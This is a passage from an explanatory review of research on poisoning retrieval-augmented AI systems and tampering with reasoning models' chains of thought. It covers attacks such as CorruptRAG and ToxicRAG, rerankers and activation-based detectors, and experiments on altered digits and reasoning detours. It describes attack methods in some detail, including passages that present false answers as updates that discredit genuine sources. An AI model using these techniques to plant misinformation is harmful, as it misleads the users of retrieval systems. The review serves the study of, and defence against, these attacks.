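| 3 | 84 | 78 | 84 |
| 4 | 90 | 88 | 93 |
| 5 | 100 | 100 | 99 |

When a single false passage appeared alongside four others, the model gave the false answer about half the time. This rate is less surprising given that many of the genuine passages a retriever fetches are on topic but don't contain the answer.

The attack also had little effect on other questions. Using the same database, the system retrieved a planted passage for three of 1,000 other questions, and none of the answers changed. An operator who monitored the system's general accuracy would see no difference.

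Most of these tests asked for a short answer with no written reasoning. Zou and colleagues also tried an agent that writes down a thought, runs a search, reads the results and repeats until it can answer. The attack succeeded on 72% of questions from Natural Questions, 58% from HotpotQA and 52% from MS-MARCO, compared with 91% to 99% in the main experiment with PaLM 2. The reasoning may have helped the agent resist the attack, but the agent also wrote its own search queries, which did not have to match the question the attacker had copied into the passage.

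### Why the early defences failed

Zou and colleagues tried four defences, including rewording the question, filtering by perplexity and removing duplicates. Rewording the question before the search was meant to stop it matching the copy in the planted passages. But retrievers match meaning, which rewording preserves, and the attack's success rate on Natural Questions fell only from 97% to 87%. Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a language model. Filtering by it can expose garbled text, but it did poorly here because a language model had written the false stories in ordinary prose. Removing duplicates achieved nothing because every planted passage was worded differently.

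The fourth defence was to fetch 50 passages instead of five, so that planted passages made up at most a tenth of what the model read. This cut the attack's success rate on HotpotQA questions from 99% to 41%, though the rate was higher if the attacker planted more passages. The researchers rightly judged this insufficient, but it helped far more than any of the filters did.

### One passage that discredits the others

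In *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued that planting five passages per question takes a lot of effort and is easy to notice. They allowed the attacker only one. Under that limit, PoisonedRAG succeeded 52% to 69% of the time on Natural Questions across four GPT models. Their own attack, CorruptRAG, succeeded 84% to 98% of the time across those models and the same three collections.

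CorruptRAG's passage begins with a copy of the question, like PoisonedRAG's. It then mentions the right answer, describes the sources for that answer as outdated, and presents the false answer as the latest information. One version uses a fixed template. In the other, a language model rewrites the template as connected prose so that the passage can also mislead the system on related questions. Removing the word "outdated" or "latest" made little difference to how well the attack worked.

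PoisonedRAG's attack could fail when a planted passage mentioned the right answer. One passage said that an ion "typically known as" acetate had a new name, and GPT-3.5 answered acetate. CorruptRAG also mentions the right answer, but does so to explain why other passages still give it.

Bayes' rule shows why this is effective. Suppose a model has to decide whether an answer has changed. It has read several passages giving the old answer and one notice of a change. If the passages are independent, then

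odds of a change = prior odds × P(old passages | change) / P(old passages | no change) × P(notice | change) / P(notice | no change)

Soon after a real change, a database would still be full of passages giving the old answer. The first ratio is therefore close to 1, and the genuine passages barely count against the notice, however many there are. The decision depends on the last ratio, and so on how likely someone is to write such a notice when nothing has changed. A person would check who published the notice and when, but a model usually sees only the text of the passage, where an attacker can write any date or publisher.

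Nobody has shown that models weigh evidence this way, but the calculation means that careful reasoning alone doesn't protect against this framing. Developers also can't simply train models to distrust updates, because a main purpose of retrieval is to replace what a model learned in training with newer information.

Defences designed for injected commands were ineffective against CorruptRAG. Zhang and colleagues used a language model to screen passages, and it caught 95% of those containing a command. But it caught only 10% of CorruptRAG's passages, while wrongly flagging 20% of clean ones. Supplying extra passages with the correct answer lowered PoisonedRAG's success rate from 69% to 14% on Natural Questions, but CorruptRAG's only from 97% to 80%, as one would expect if its passage gives the model a reason to dismiss the others.

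### Adding a cause and a consensus

*ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the false update a more elaborate story. The passage states the accepted answer, invents events that overturned it, and names several institutions that supposedly endorse the new answer. In the paper's example, the question is who played Mr Willoughby in the 1995 film of *Sense and Sensibility*. The passage says that older cast lists name Greg Wise, but that newly catalogued studio contracts corrected an error and film archives now credit Hugh Grant. A language model writes the passage and revises it up to twice if a test model does not give the false answer.

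ToxicRAG planted one passage per question and succeeded on 86% to 91% of questions from Natural Questions, 74% to 80% from HotpotQA and 61% to 63% from MS-MARCO, across four models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. It equalled or beat the best rival attack in all twelve combinations of model and dataset, by up to 11 percentage points. Each figure comes from a single run on 100 questions, and the attacks may not have been tested on the same questions, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

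The databases were also tiny. For Natural Questions, Lu and colleagues indexed between 115 and 127 genuine passages together with all 100 planted ones, so nearly half of the database was false. HotpotQA had 200 genuine passages. MS-MARCO had 9,139, and a planted passage reached the model for only 66% of its questions. Since the attack succeeded on about 62%, it must have worked nearly every time the model read a planted passage. ToxicRAG's passages seem very persuasive but harder to get retrieved than CorruptRAG's. At least one CorruptRAG passage reached the model for 83% of the questions.

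It is unclear which part of the story changes the models' answers. Varying the number of named institutions from 5 to 25 had little effect, and Lu and colleagues did not test the passage without the institutions or without the invented events. Agreement among independent institutions is strong evidence, but here one author wrote all the endorsements in a single passage, so together they are no stronger evidence than one claim by that author.

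### How many genuine passages compete

*Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025), from the research group that devised CorruptRAG, compares 13 attacks and seven defences on common terms. The main variable was the number of genuine passages containing the right answer. For most questions from the Natural Questions dataset, only one of the five passages the system normally fetched contained the right answer. The researchers made medium and large expansions of each of five databases by adding correct passages that closely matched the questions. The table gives attack success rates with GPT-4o-mini.

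| Database | PoisonedRAG (%) | CorruptRAG, template (%) | CorruptRAG, rewritten (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, original | 62 | 89 | 88 |
| Natural Questions, medium expansion | 11 | 14 | 50 |
| Natural Questions, large expansion | 3 | 0 | 20 |
| MS-MARCO, original | 81 | 76 | 96 |
| MS-MARCO, medium expansion | 30 | 7 | 66 |
| MS-MARCO, large expansion | 8 | 2 | 44 |

The attacks failed in the expanded databases mainly because the retriever fetched genuine passages instead of the planted ones. On Natural Questions, the retrieval score for CorruptRAG's template fell from 0.86 to 0.07 and then to zero, on a scale from 0 to 1. The retriever fetched the rewritten version more often than the template, and when it did, that version still misled the model, even among many correct passages.

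This makes the success rates in the earlier studies hard to apply to a real system without knowing what else is in its database. A false passage about a widely covered fact will compete with many genuine ones, but there may be only one or none for obscure facts and recent events, which people are more likely to need to search for. The added passages were also unusually helpful to the defender, because the researchers wrote them to match the exact questions under attack.

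Zhang and colleagues ran the attacks on the original Natural Questions against ten models, including DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, and DeepSeek-V3, a conventional model built on the same base. PoisonedRAG succeeded on 69% of questions with either model. CorruptRAG's template succeeded on 89% with either, and the rewritten version succeeded on 91% with R1 and 93% with V3. Reasoning made little difference in this test, which fits the Bayesian argument, since a longer chain of thought gives the model no new information about where a passage came from.

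The researchers identified Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the most resistant model. Its advantage was largest against commands planted in passages, which succeeded on 65% of questions with Claude and 94% with GPT-4o-mini. CorruptRAG's two versions still succeeded against Claude 85% and 79% of the time.

### Rerankers

Many commercial systems add a model called a reranker between the retriever and the language model. The retriever is fast but crude because it encodes each passage without reference to the question. The reranker processes the question and a passage together and scores how well they fit. This is too slow for millions of passages, so the reranker sorts only the retriever's best candidates.

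Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, found that ordinary rerankers block much of the older attacks. They trained two rerankers on 1,000 ordinary questions per collection, with no examples of poisoning. The retriever supplied 100 candidate passages and the reranker kept five. The table shows results for Natural Questions with Llama-3-8B and the MiniLM reranker, when the attacker planted five passages per question.

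| Attack | Success without reranker (%) | Success with reranker (%) | Accuracy without reranker (%) | Accuracy with reranker (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 33.4 | 37.4 |
| PoisonedRAG | 72.6 | 34.8 | 8.8 | 28.6 |
| CorruptRAG, template | 85.8 | 3.0 | 4.2 | 36.6 |
| CorruptRAG, rewritten | 85.0 | 27.2 | 3.8 | 28.2 |

The reranker raised accuracy by four points when there was no attack, so unlike most defences it has no drawback in normal use except the extra computing time. Yang and colleagues think it detects when a question doesn't fit the text that follows. They also appended the target question to every candidate passage before scoring, which cancels the advantage of a passage that already contains a copy. Some of the protection may come from that step rather than from the reranker.

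They then wrote passages for the reranker that read like focused encyclopedia entries and state the false answer outright. An attacker can write these without access to the system. They raised the success rate with the reranker in place to 63.0%. An attacker who has the reranker's parameters can also alter individual characters to raise a passage's score. Changing about 1% of the text raised the success rate to 72.2%, and a single planted passage achieved 58.6%. The altered passages also worked against a reranker they had not been designed for, where the success rate on MS-MARCO fell from 53.0% to 51.4%.

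A reranker scores passages for relevance and coherence. A false passage can score well on both, so even better reranking can't stop every attack. Reranking does block carelessly written attacks, so tests without a reranker overstate the danger to systems that have one.

### Filtering and voting, and what they cost

The other defences in the benchmark act on the passages after retrieval. One is the perplexity filter that Zou and colleagues had already tried. InstructRAG has the model explain how to get the right answer from unreliable documents. RobustRAG gets an answer from each passage separately and then combines the answers, so one passage can't influence how the model reads another. TrustRAG filters the passages and changes how the system uses those that remain. The table gives results on Natural Questions.

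| Defence | PoisonedRAG success (%) | CorruptRAG (rewritten) success (%) | Accuracy under CorruptRAG (%) | Accuracy under a failed attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | 88 | 4 | 99 |
| Perplexity filter | 60 | 89 | 4 | 96 |
| InstructRAG | 57 | 62 | 37 | 98 |
| RobustRAG | 31 | 26 | 46 | 84 |
| TrustRAG | 5 | 4 | 70 | 82 |

The last column indirectly estimates how much each defense lowers accuracy when there is no attack. It shows results under Phantom, an attack meant to make the system refuse questions containing a trigger. Phantom's passages almost never reached the undefended model, so these results are close to what one would see with no attack. The undefended accuracy is so high because Phantom was tested on a different set of questions. On those questions, TrustRAG lowered accuracy by 17 points and RobustRAG by 15.

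RobustRAG has the model answer from each passage separately, so a passage that calls the others outdated can't affect how the model reads them. This removes CorruptRAG's main advantage. Separate reading works well for questions that one passage can answer, but poorly for reasoning that must combine facts from several documents. Voting also depends on most of the passages being sound.

TrustRAG did not keep attack success rates low against newer attacks. Yang and colleagues found that it reduced the success rate of the encyclopedia-style passages with altered characters only from 72.2% to 48.0%, and that RobustRAG reduced it only to 69.2%. Answering 100 questions took 16.8 minutes with TrustRAG and 25.3 minutes with RobustRAG, compared with 3.4 minutes without a defence.

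### Detecting poisoned answers inside the model

Tan, Luan and colleagues (2024), in *RevPRAG*, examined the language model's activations rather than the passages it read. Activations are the numbers a model computes in each layer while processing text. The researchers recorded them at the last token before the answer began, both when the model had read accurate passages and answered correctly, and when it had read planted passages and given the attacker's answer. They trained a small neural network to separate the two groups, and classified each new case by its closest match among 100 labelled examples.

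Across five models and the three usual collections, the detector caught between 97.0% and 99.9% of poisoned answers. It wrongly flagged between 0.1% and 7.0% of correct ones, mostly under 3%. It worked about equally well when only one of the five passages was planted, and took about two milliseconds per answer. It doesn't change the answers, so its effect on accuracy depends on what the operator does with flagged ones. If the system withholds them, it loses the correct answers flagged by mistake.

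False alarms matter more when attacks are rare. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is poisoned, and the detector catches 98% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Out of 100,000 answers, it would flag 98 poisoned and 999 unpoisoned ones, so only about one flag in eleven would be right.

The method also needs access to the model's activations, which companies that sell API access do not normally give customers. Tan and colleagues tested it on models from GPT-2 XL to Llama-3-8B, all small and now old, and on attacks that did not try to evade detection. The two groups of training examples also leave out truthful passages that correct something the model learned in training. The activations these passages produce might resemble those of a poisoned answer, so the detector might flag the corrections that retrieval is supposed to provide.

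After a wrong answer reaches users, the operator can try to find and delete the passage that caused it. Lu and colleagues mention two tools for tracing such passages, RAGForensics and RAGOrigin, but did not test ToxicRAG against them. Tracing protects later users only if somebody notices the error. Zou and colleagues doubted that checking passages by hand after each mistake would be practical, because models make mistakes for many reasons other than planted passages.

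### Who can write to the database

Besides write access to the database, all of these attacks require the attacker to know roughly what users will ask. The exact wording matters little, since rewording the questions failed as a defense. Zou and colleagues cite a conservative estimate that attackers could edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. They also built a chatbot on a 2018 copy of English Wikipedia, split into 21 million passages, and the attack succeeded on 94% to 100% of questions. However, they inserted the false passages directly into the copy, so Wikipedia editors had no chance to remove them.

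The other studies also used local collections, and none placed a false page on the live web. An attacker who did so would need a search engine to index the page and rank it above established sites, which these experiments did not test. When the benchmark system rewrote each question using the preceding dialogue, planted passages matched the rewritten question less well and the attack succeeded less often. Systems that search only when they need to were also less exposed, though this helps little with questions the model can't answer from memory.

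A company's private database has fewer potential attackers, mainly insiders and anyone whose documents the company files automatically. But it may hold only one or two documents on a given question, and a single false passage works best when there are so few others on the same question.

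## Reasoning models given wrong reasoning to continue (2025 to 2026)

A planted passage appears in a model's context as someone else's claim. False material can also appear there as the model's own earlier reasoning, if the software stores a chain of thought and feeds it back, or if one model continues what another has written.

In early 2025, researchers expected reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 to be more robust to wrong reasoning because they rechecked their own steps as they worked. Such models were better at finding mistakes when asked, though not in every case. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) compared how often models could locate the first wrong step in a chain of reasoning. In multistep arithmetic problems, OpenAI's o3 found it 91.0% of the time, compared with 44.0% for the older GPT-4.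 In logical deduction, however, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output scored 25.0%, below GPT-4's 40.7%.

Finding an error on request is easier than noticing one while solving a problem. Three studies tested what models do when given wrong reasoning. Cui, Hooi and colleagues (2025), in *Process or Result?*, changed the result of a calculation. Li and Goyal (2025), in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, inserted reasoning about a different question. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, supplied wrong solutions that other models had written by mistake. Only the changed result resembles a deliberate attack, because an attacker would want a specific and plausible wrong answer. Reasoning about a different question is conspicuous, and nobody controls which answer a natural mistake produces.

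### One changed digit

Cui and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 multiply 38,697,082 by 4,133,991, and it correctly got 159,973,388,714,262. They changed one digit of the product in its chain of thought, making it one million too large, and left the working unchanged. Then they asked the question again with the altered chain attached and a line introducing it as the model's previous thinking. They also gave R1's altered chains to OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini, Kimi k1.5 and Doubao, for which that line was untrue. Each model had to solve the problem unaided before it was given an altered chain.

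Cui and colleagues called the resulting failure "Compromising Thought". In one reply, R1 redid the multiplication in parts and added them correctly until it reached 159,973,350,017,180, with only 38,697,082 left to add. It then gave the total as 159,973,389,714,262, which was the altered product and one million too high. Doubao made a similar error in a long addition. Working column by column, it found a 9 for the hundred-millions place but wrote a 7 in its answer, as in the altered chain.

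One test problem was a version of the egg problem with very large numbers, in which a woman sells 6,031,872 eggs at 7 dollars each. The correct total is 42,223,104 dollars, but the altered chain gave 42,225,104. Kimi k1.5 correctly split the product into 42,000,000 and 223,104, but then gave their sum as 42,225,104. The prompt included a warning that the earlier thinking might contain errors. In each of these replies the method is sound and nearly every line is right, so a reader would have to redo the last addition to find the mistake.

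### How to read the compromising rate

To score the answers, Cui and colleagues defined a compromising rate:

r = D_T / (2D_T − D_CPT)

D_T is the number of changed digits, and D_CPT is the number of those that appear in the model's answer. The ratio r is D_T / 2D_T = 0.5 if the model adopts none of the changed digits and D_T / D_T = 1 if it adopts all of them. If it adopts two of four, r is 4/6, or about 0.67.

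On this scale, an average of 0.5 means that the model was never misled, not that it was misled half the time. When the researchers changed a single digit, an average of r means that the model adopted the changed digit in a share 2r − 1 of cases, so an average of 0.75 means it did so half the time.

They also gave a rate of 2 when an answer had more wrong digits than they had changed. In one of these cases, R1 did its own multiplication and stopped one addition too early, at 159,973,350,017,180. In another, it rounded both numbers and answered 160 trillion. These are arithmetic errors, not signs that R1 relied on the altered chain, so averages that include them are harder to interpret.

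### Warnings helped some models

The researchers tried three warnings. In the mildest, they told the model that the earlier thinking might contain errors. In a firmer one, they told it that there were errors and that it should ignore them. The last added a forced opening to the model's reply that committed the model to starting over. The table gives the compromising rates for six word problems, each with one changed digit.

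| Model | No warning | Possible errors | Definite errors | Definite errors and forced opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| Kimi k1.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |
| Doubao | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |
| o1 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| o3-mini | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

Six problems are too few to rank the models. R1's figures seem to rest on only three, because it stopped without answering the other three and the scoring excludes such cases. Two adopted digits in three problems would produce its 0.83. The warnings apparently made o3-mini worse, but one or two changed answers could account for that.

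The plain arithmetic tests used additions of 15-digit and 13-digit numbers and multiplications like the one above, with one to six digits of the results changed. Without a warning, the altered results misled every model to some extent, especially R1. The forced opening worked best overall. The two milder warnings helped most models but made o1 more likely to adopt the false digits. Models detected larger changes more often than smaller ones.

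Models usually thought less when given an altered chain. Some of the new chains took over 60% less time than the originals. A careful model ought to need longer, since it has to solve the problem, check the earlier working and compare the two results. On the word problems, o3-mini took longer than it had unaided and resisted the altered chains better than R1, which took less time. The ability to check evidently helps little if a plausible result leads the model to skip the calculation.

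The checks in the supplied chain may have made this worse. One altered chain added up the numbers a second way, reached the false total again and ended with a statement of confidence. Models resisted the wrong reasoning better when Cui and colleagues deleted such passages of reflection. Deleting the verification steps also helped, as did inserting unrelated reasoning about angles. The deletions probably helped because they removed text confirming the false number, though the researchers did not test this directly.

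R1 very often stopped without an answer even when given back its own unaltered chain for a word problem, so the false digit in the tampered chains was not the cause.

### A detour into another problem

Li and Goyal wanted to know whether several models could share one chain of thought, with a large model handling the hard steps and a small one the routine steps. This requires a model to recover when another model's reasoning misleads it. They defined recoverability as the share of such cases in which the model still reaches the right answer.

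Their test begins with a question q that the model can solve. They cut its correct reasoning at some point, keeping the first part, r_own. After it they insert r_detour, the first 20% of the same model's reasoning about a different question, joined on by a short phrase of the kind models use when they reconsider. The model then continues:

(r, a) ~ M(· | q, [r_own, r_detour])

Here M is the model, r the rest of its reasoning and a its answer. Cui and colleagues put the altered chain in the prompt, where the model read it before starting a new chain. In this case, the text is inserted into the model's current chain of thought, and the model continues from the middle of it. The inserted text is about something else and can be entirely true, but a model that continues it will answer the wrong question.

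Li and Goyal tested 15 open models in mathematics and 14 of them in coding. On questions that every model had answered correctly in all eight attempts, average recoverability was 74.9% in mathematics and 59.1% in coding. The table gives mathematics results for eight of the models. The benchmark score is each model's average on five ordinary mathematics tests.

| Model | Benchmark score (%) | Recoverability (%) | Detour at the very start (%) | Detour at 80% of the chain (%) |
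|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-1.5B | 47.5 | 60.6 | 44.0 | 62.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 59.9 | 98.4 | 97.0 | 98.0 |
| LIMO-32B | 67.3 | 29.3 | 18.0 | 31.0 |
| R1-Qwen-32B | 72.3 | 69.8 | 21.0 | 88.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 79.1 | 85.9 | 71.0 | 89.5 |
| QwQ-32B | 80.5 | 79.7 | 53.0 | 91.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.0 | 71.8 | 32.5 | 82.5 |
| AM-Thinking-32B | 82.6 | 33.4 | 16.5 | 44.0 |

Benchmark scores are mostly a poor predictor of whether a model will recover from wrong reasoning. AM-Thinking-32B was the best of the 15 at mathematics and the second worst at recovering, while the much weaker Qwen3-1.7B almost always recovered. Li and Goyal describe stronger models as often more fragile. That holds within the Qwen3 family, where recoverability falls from 98.4% to 85.9% to 71.8% as the models grow from 1.7 to 8 to 32 billion parameters. It doesn't hold among the models that learned from DeepSeek-R1, where the smallest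 recovered less often than the larger ones. In coding, the three best models recovered only 41% to 48% of the time, but so did the weakest.

Two further tests suggest that the content of the detours caused the failures, rather than the unfamiliarity of the text. Models recovered about as often from detours written by other models as from their own. AM-Thinking-32B, for example, recovered 33.9% of the time from other models' detours and 33.4% of the time from its own. And when Li and Goyal gave a model the start of a stronger model's correct reasoning, on questions it could already solve, it still got at least 98% right.

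However, correct reasoning did little to help models with questions they could not already solve. On the mathematics questions that all ten models in this test had failed, none got more than 9.2% right with this help, and some rejected a correct answer they had been given. Models therefore do not always believe what their chain contains. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026), a later paper about training models to recover from wrong reasoning, describes their trust in stronger terms, with models often treating the visible reasoning as authoritative.

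A detour at the very start of the chain of thought did the most damage. Models usually open by restating the question, and a detour at the start replaces that restatement. The question is still in the prompt, but apparently that does not make up for the missing restatement. When Li and Goyal kept the model's first paragraph and put the detour after it, R1-Qwen-32B's recoverability at the start rose from 21.0% to 74.5%. A chain cut at 80% already contains its first paragraph, so keeping that paragraph should have changed nothing at that point. Yet Qwen3-30B-A3B's recoverability there fell from 95.5% to 66.0%, so the two sets of runs may have differed in some other way.

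### What training changed

The 15 models differ in too many respects to show why some recover and others don't, so Li and Goyal trained versions of Qwen2.5 with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. They used only correct solutions by AM-Thinking-32B, QwQ-32B or Qwen3-32B. The models trained on AM-Thinking-32B's solutions scored about as well as the others on ordinary problems but recovered significantly less often, and a 7-billion-parameter version showed the same gap. Training on examples with no wrong answers can evidently transfer this weakness, so checking the answers in a training set would not reveal it.

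Li and Goyal then closed the gap by training the students of AM-Thinking-32B with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. Recoverability rose by 15.3 to 28.9 points, and benchmark scores rose by 5.4 to 7.6. They suggest that examples of good solutions teach a model what correct reasoning looks like, whereas reinforcement learning also makes it practise recovering from mistakes. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) applies a similar idea by starting training attempts from the openings of failed ones. However, reinforcement learning does not guarantee high recoverability, because AM-Thinking-32B had also been trained with it.

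The amount of training data also mattered. LIMO-32B, the least recoverable model, came from a project that trained on just 817 carefully selected examples. When Li and Goyal trained models on sets of about 600 or 800 such examples, recoverability varied widely between versions saved at different points in training, even when their benchmark scores were similar, so a developer who picks a version by benchmark score alone could get a fragile one. Models trained on 8,000 or more examples varied much less.

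### Why another test found little damage

von Recum and colleagues reached a much more reassuring conclusion. They interrupted the reasoning of nine open models with seven kinds of change, including a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact, a paragraph from Wikipedia and the opening of an unrelated chain of thought. The models nearly always recovered. Larger models did better, and early interruptions did more harm than late ones. Several of the models, such as QwQ-32B, were also in Li and Goyal's study.

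The scoring explains part of the difference. Von Recum and colleagues let a model continue from each altered chain eight times and counted it as robust if at least five answers were right. A model that recovered in 80% of attempts at every problem would score about 94% under this method. Their interruptions were also shorter. Apart from paraphrasing, each affected a single step, while Li and Goyal inserted a fifth of a whole chain. Some of the unrelated openings were about subjects like bias in machine learning, which a model can easily detect as out of place in a mathematics problem.

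Recovery often began with an expression of doubt such as "wait" or "let me check". When the researchers paraphrased the earlier reasoning, the models expressed less doubt and got fewer answers right. Irrelevant or misleading insertions sometimes made the chain of thought more than three times as long, so polluted reasoning can cost an operator money even when the model still answers correctly.

The difficulty of the problem also affects how often a wrong step leads to a wrong answer. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took correct chains of thought, changed one step, cut the chain there and made the model continue. Google's Gemma-2-9B then answered wrongly in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K's school math problems, 22.3% on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Because they had changed numbers in GSM8K and statements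 in the other two, they also tried swapping the two kinds of change. Changed statements led to wrong answers in 6.5% of GSM8K cases, and changed numbers did so in 64.5% of cases on the hard arithmetic from BIG-Bench. Difficulty accounted for almost all of the variation that their statistical analysis explained.

This makes sense if a model relies on its written steps only when it can't get the answer without them. Gemma can subtract one egg from ten whatever the previous line contains, but it can't multiply two long numbers without written steps. In nearly all of the GSM8K cases, it reached the right answer without mentioning the wrong step, so the written reasoning contained an error that had no effect on the answer. A model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 passed on fewer errors than Gemma, and its failures depended less on difficulty.

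Every model could reliably solve Li and Goyal's shared questions, so difficulty doesn't explain the results. A detour harms reasoning by replacing the question, which can happen however easy the question is.

### Learning from a failed attempt

Many AI systems often look at a failed attempt before trying again. Cheng and colleagues found that this can backfire because a wrong draft makes similar errors more likely, an effect called contextual drag.

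They tested 11 models on eight tasks: four sets of competition mathematics, two sets of exam questions, one set of code reasoning problems and a number puzzle. For each task, the drafts came from the three best open models, so the mistakes were ones capable models make. They put one or two wrong drafts in the prompt, without the hidden thinking behind them, and told the model to check each draft, give a verdict and then write a correct solution.

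The researchers kept only problems that the draft-writing models had solved in some attempts but not others. That left 10 of the 30 problems in AIME24 (an American competition from 2024), 13 of 30 in AIME25 and 21 of 30 in HMMT25 (a university-run tournament). They sampled 16 answers per problem. The table shows accuracy with no draft and with one wrong draft.

| Model | AIME24, no draft (%) | AIME24, wrong draft (%) | AIME25, no draft (%) | AIME25, wrong draft (%) | HMMT25, no draft (%) | HMMT25, wrong draft (%) |
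|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.8 | 98.8 | 94.2 | 90.4 | 99.4 | 99.4 |
| GPT-5 | 88.8 | 88.1 | 87.5 | 81.7 | 91.1 | 84.8 |
| Nemotron-32B | 83.8 | 67.5 | 78.4 | 61.5 | 80.4 | 65.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.3 | 43.8 | 66.8 | 55.3 | 61.0 | 48.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0 | 41.3 | 54.8 | 31.3 | 49.7 | 36.9 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9 | 17.5 | 51.9 | 18.8 | 58.6 | 20.5 |

On AIME24, GPT-OSS-20B lost two thirds of its accuracy, while GPT-5 lost one answer in 160. But GPT-5 lost about six points on each of the other two sets. The proprietary models were tested only on mathematics, and many of the problems were too easy for these models to reveal much about the attack's effect.

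The choice of problems also makes the losses look larger than they would in ordinary use. If a wrong draft had no effect on the other 20 problems of AIME24, GPT-OSS-20B's loss over the whole competition would be about 11 points instead of 34.

A further experiment by Cheng and colleagues casts doubt on the most dramatic figures. Without the instruction to check the draft, GPT-OSS-20B scored 41.3% on AIME24 instead of 17.5%, and 46.6% on AIME25 instead of 18.8%. Most of its loss on those tests therefore came from the combination of the draft and the instruction. Nemotron-32B and Qwen3-32B scored about the same on AIME24 with or without the instruction. The draft alone still lowered GPT-OSS-20B's score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 47.0% to 26.7%.

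Adding more wrong drafts generally lowered accuracy, while correct drafts usually raised it a lot. In practice, a model revising its own work has no sure way to check whether its draft is correct. Cheng and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B answer a question and then revise its answer repeatedly, with only the latest version in its context, and accuracy fell from round to round. Taking a majority vote over the same number of separate answers raised accuracy, because mistakes in one answer could not carry over into another.

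### What the next attempt inherits

A model might do worse after reading a wrong draft just because the prompt is longer or more confusing. To test whether it adopts the draft's approach, Cheng and colleagues used the Game of 24, where the player uses arithmetic to make 24 from four numbers. Any solution forms a tree whose nodes are the four numbers, at the ends of the branches, and the operations, where branches meet. The tree edit distance between two solutions is the smallest number of single-node insertions, deletions and relabelings that turns one tree into the other.

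With the numbers 2, 3, 4 and 6, a wrong draft might be (6 × 4) + (3 − 2) = 25. Replacing the plus sign with a multiplication sign gives a correct solution, (6 × 4) × (3 − 2) = 24, at a distance of one from the draft. Another correct solution, 3 × (6 + 4 − 2), has a different structure and is several changes away.

The researchers measured how far each model's solutions were from the wrong draft, both when the model had seen the draft and when it hadn't. Solutions written after reading the draft were consistently closer to it. The prompt allowed the model to reuse sound ideas, but removing that permission made little difference.

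Staying close to the draft is not a fault in itself, as the one-change repair above shows. Solutions generally stayed closer to the draft even when the model had recognised it as wrong, and in those cases GPT-OSS-20B was as accurate as it was without a draft. This makes it more likely that models take over part of the draft's structure. It also makes it less likely that the similarity arose only because models made more mistakes after reading a draft and wrong solutions might resemble one another anyway.

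### Telling the model that the draft is wrong

If models went wrong only because they failed to spot the error, a reliable warning should fix the problem. Cheng and colleagues rewrote the prompt to state repeatedly that the draft's answer was incorrect and that the model must not copy it. Separately, they selected the runs without this warning in which the model had itself judged the draft to be wrong. The table gives the results for AIME24.

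| Model | No draft (%) | Wrong draft (%) | Draft labelled wrong (%) | Model judged it wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-32B | 83.8 | 67.5 | 76.9 | 93.3 |
| Nemotron-7B | 67.5 | 53.1 | 60.6 | 76.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.3 | 43.8 | 25.0 | 53.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0 | 41.3 | 48.8 | 49.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 55.6 | 30.6 | 41.9 | 54.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 28.5 |

The label recovered part of the loss for the Nemotron and Qwen models. It had no effect on GPT-OSS-20B and made GPT-OSS-120B considerably worse, for reasons that remain unclear. On MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU, five of the six models did better with a labelled wrong draft than with no draft. Its questions are multiple-choice, so learning that one option is wrong leaves fewer to choose from, whereas ruling out one number barely helps on a competition problem with a numerical answer.

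When the Nemotron models recognised the error themselves, they did better on AIME24 than they had with no draft. Selection probably explains some of that gain, because a model that can find the flaw in a draft is more likely to understand the problem. GPT-OSS-20B had the same advantage but still scored 23 points below its result without a draft, so recognising the error did not undo the draft's influence, at least for that model.

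*AhaPro* (2026) found a similar effect in more recent models working on picture puzzles. When a model was heading for a wrong answer, it was given the evidence against that answer and then continued either with or without its earlier reasoning. Removing the reasoning reduced how often the model kept the wrong answer, by 31.7 percentage points for Qwen 3.7 Plus and 38.6 points for Qwen 3.8 Max. However, the share of correct answers rose only slightly, and removing earlier reasoning that had been right introduced new errors.

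### Cleaning the draft or retraining the model

Cheng and colleagues tried two ways of cleaning up a draft before the model used it. In the first, the model rewrites the draft to correct its mistakes, then solves the problem with the new version in view. In the second, it plans a strategy from the question alone, keeps only the draft steps that look correct and fit the plan, and then solves the problem. The table compares both methods with using the draft unchanged, all without an instruction to check the draft.

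| Model and task | No draft (%) | Wrong draft (%) | Rewritten draft (%) | Filtered draft (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, HMMT25 | 58.6 | 42.3 | 62.2 | 45.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, GPQA | 47.0 | 26.7 | 33.3 | 43.7 |
| Qwen3-32B, HMMT25 | 49.7 | 40.8 | 48.8 | 43.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, GPQA | 57.6 | 22.7 | 27.0 | 58.4 |
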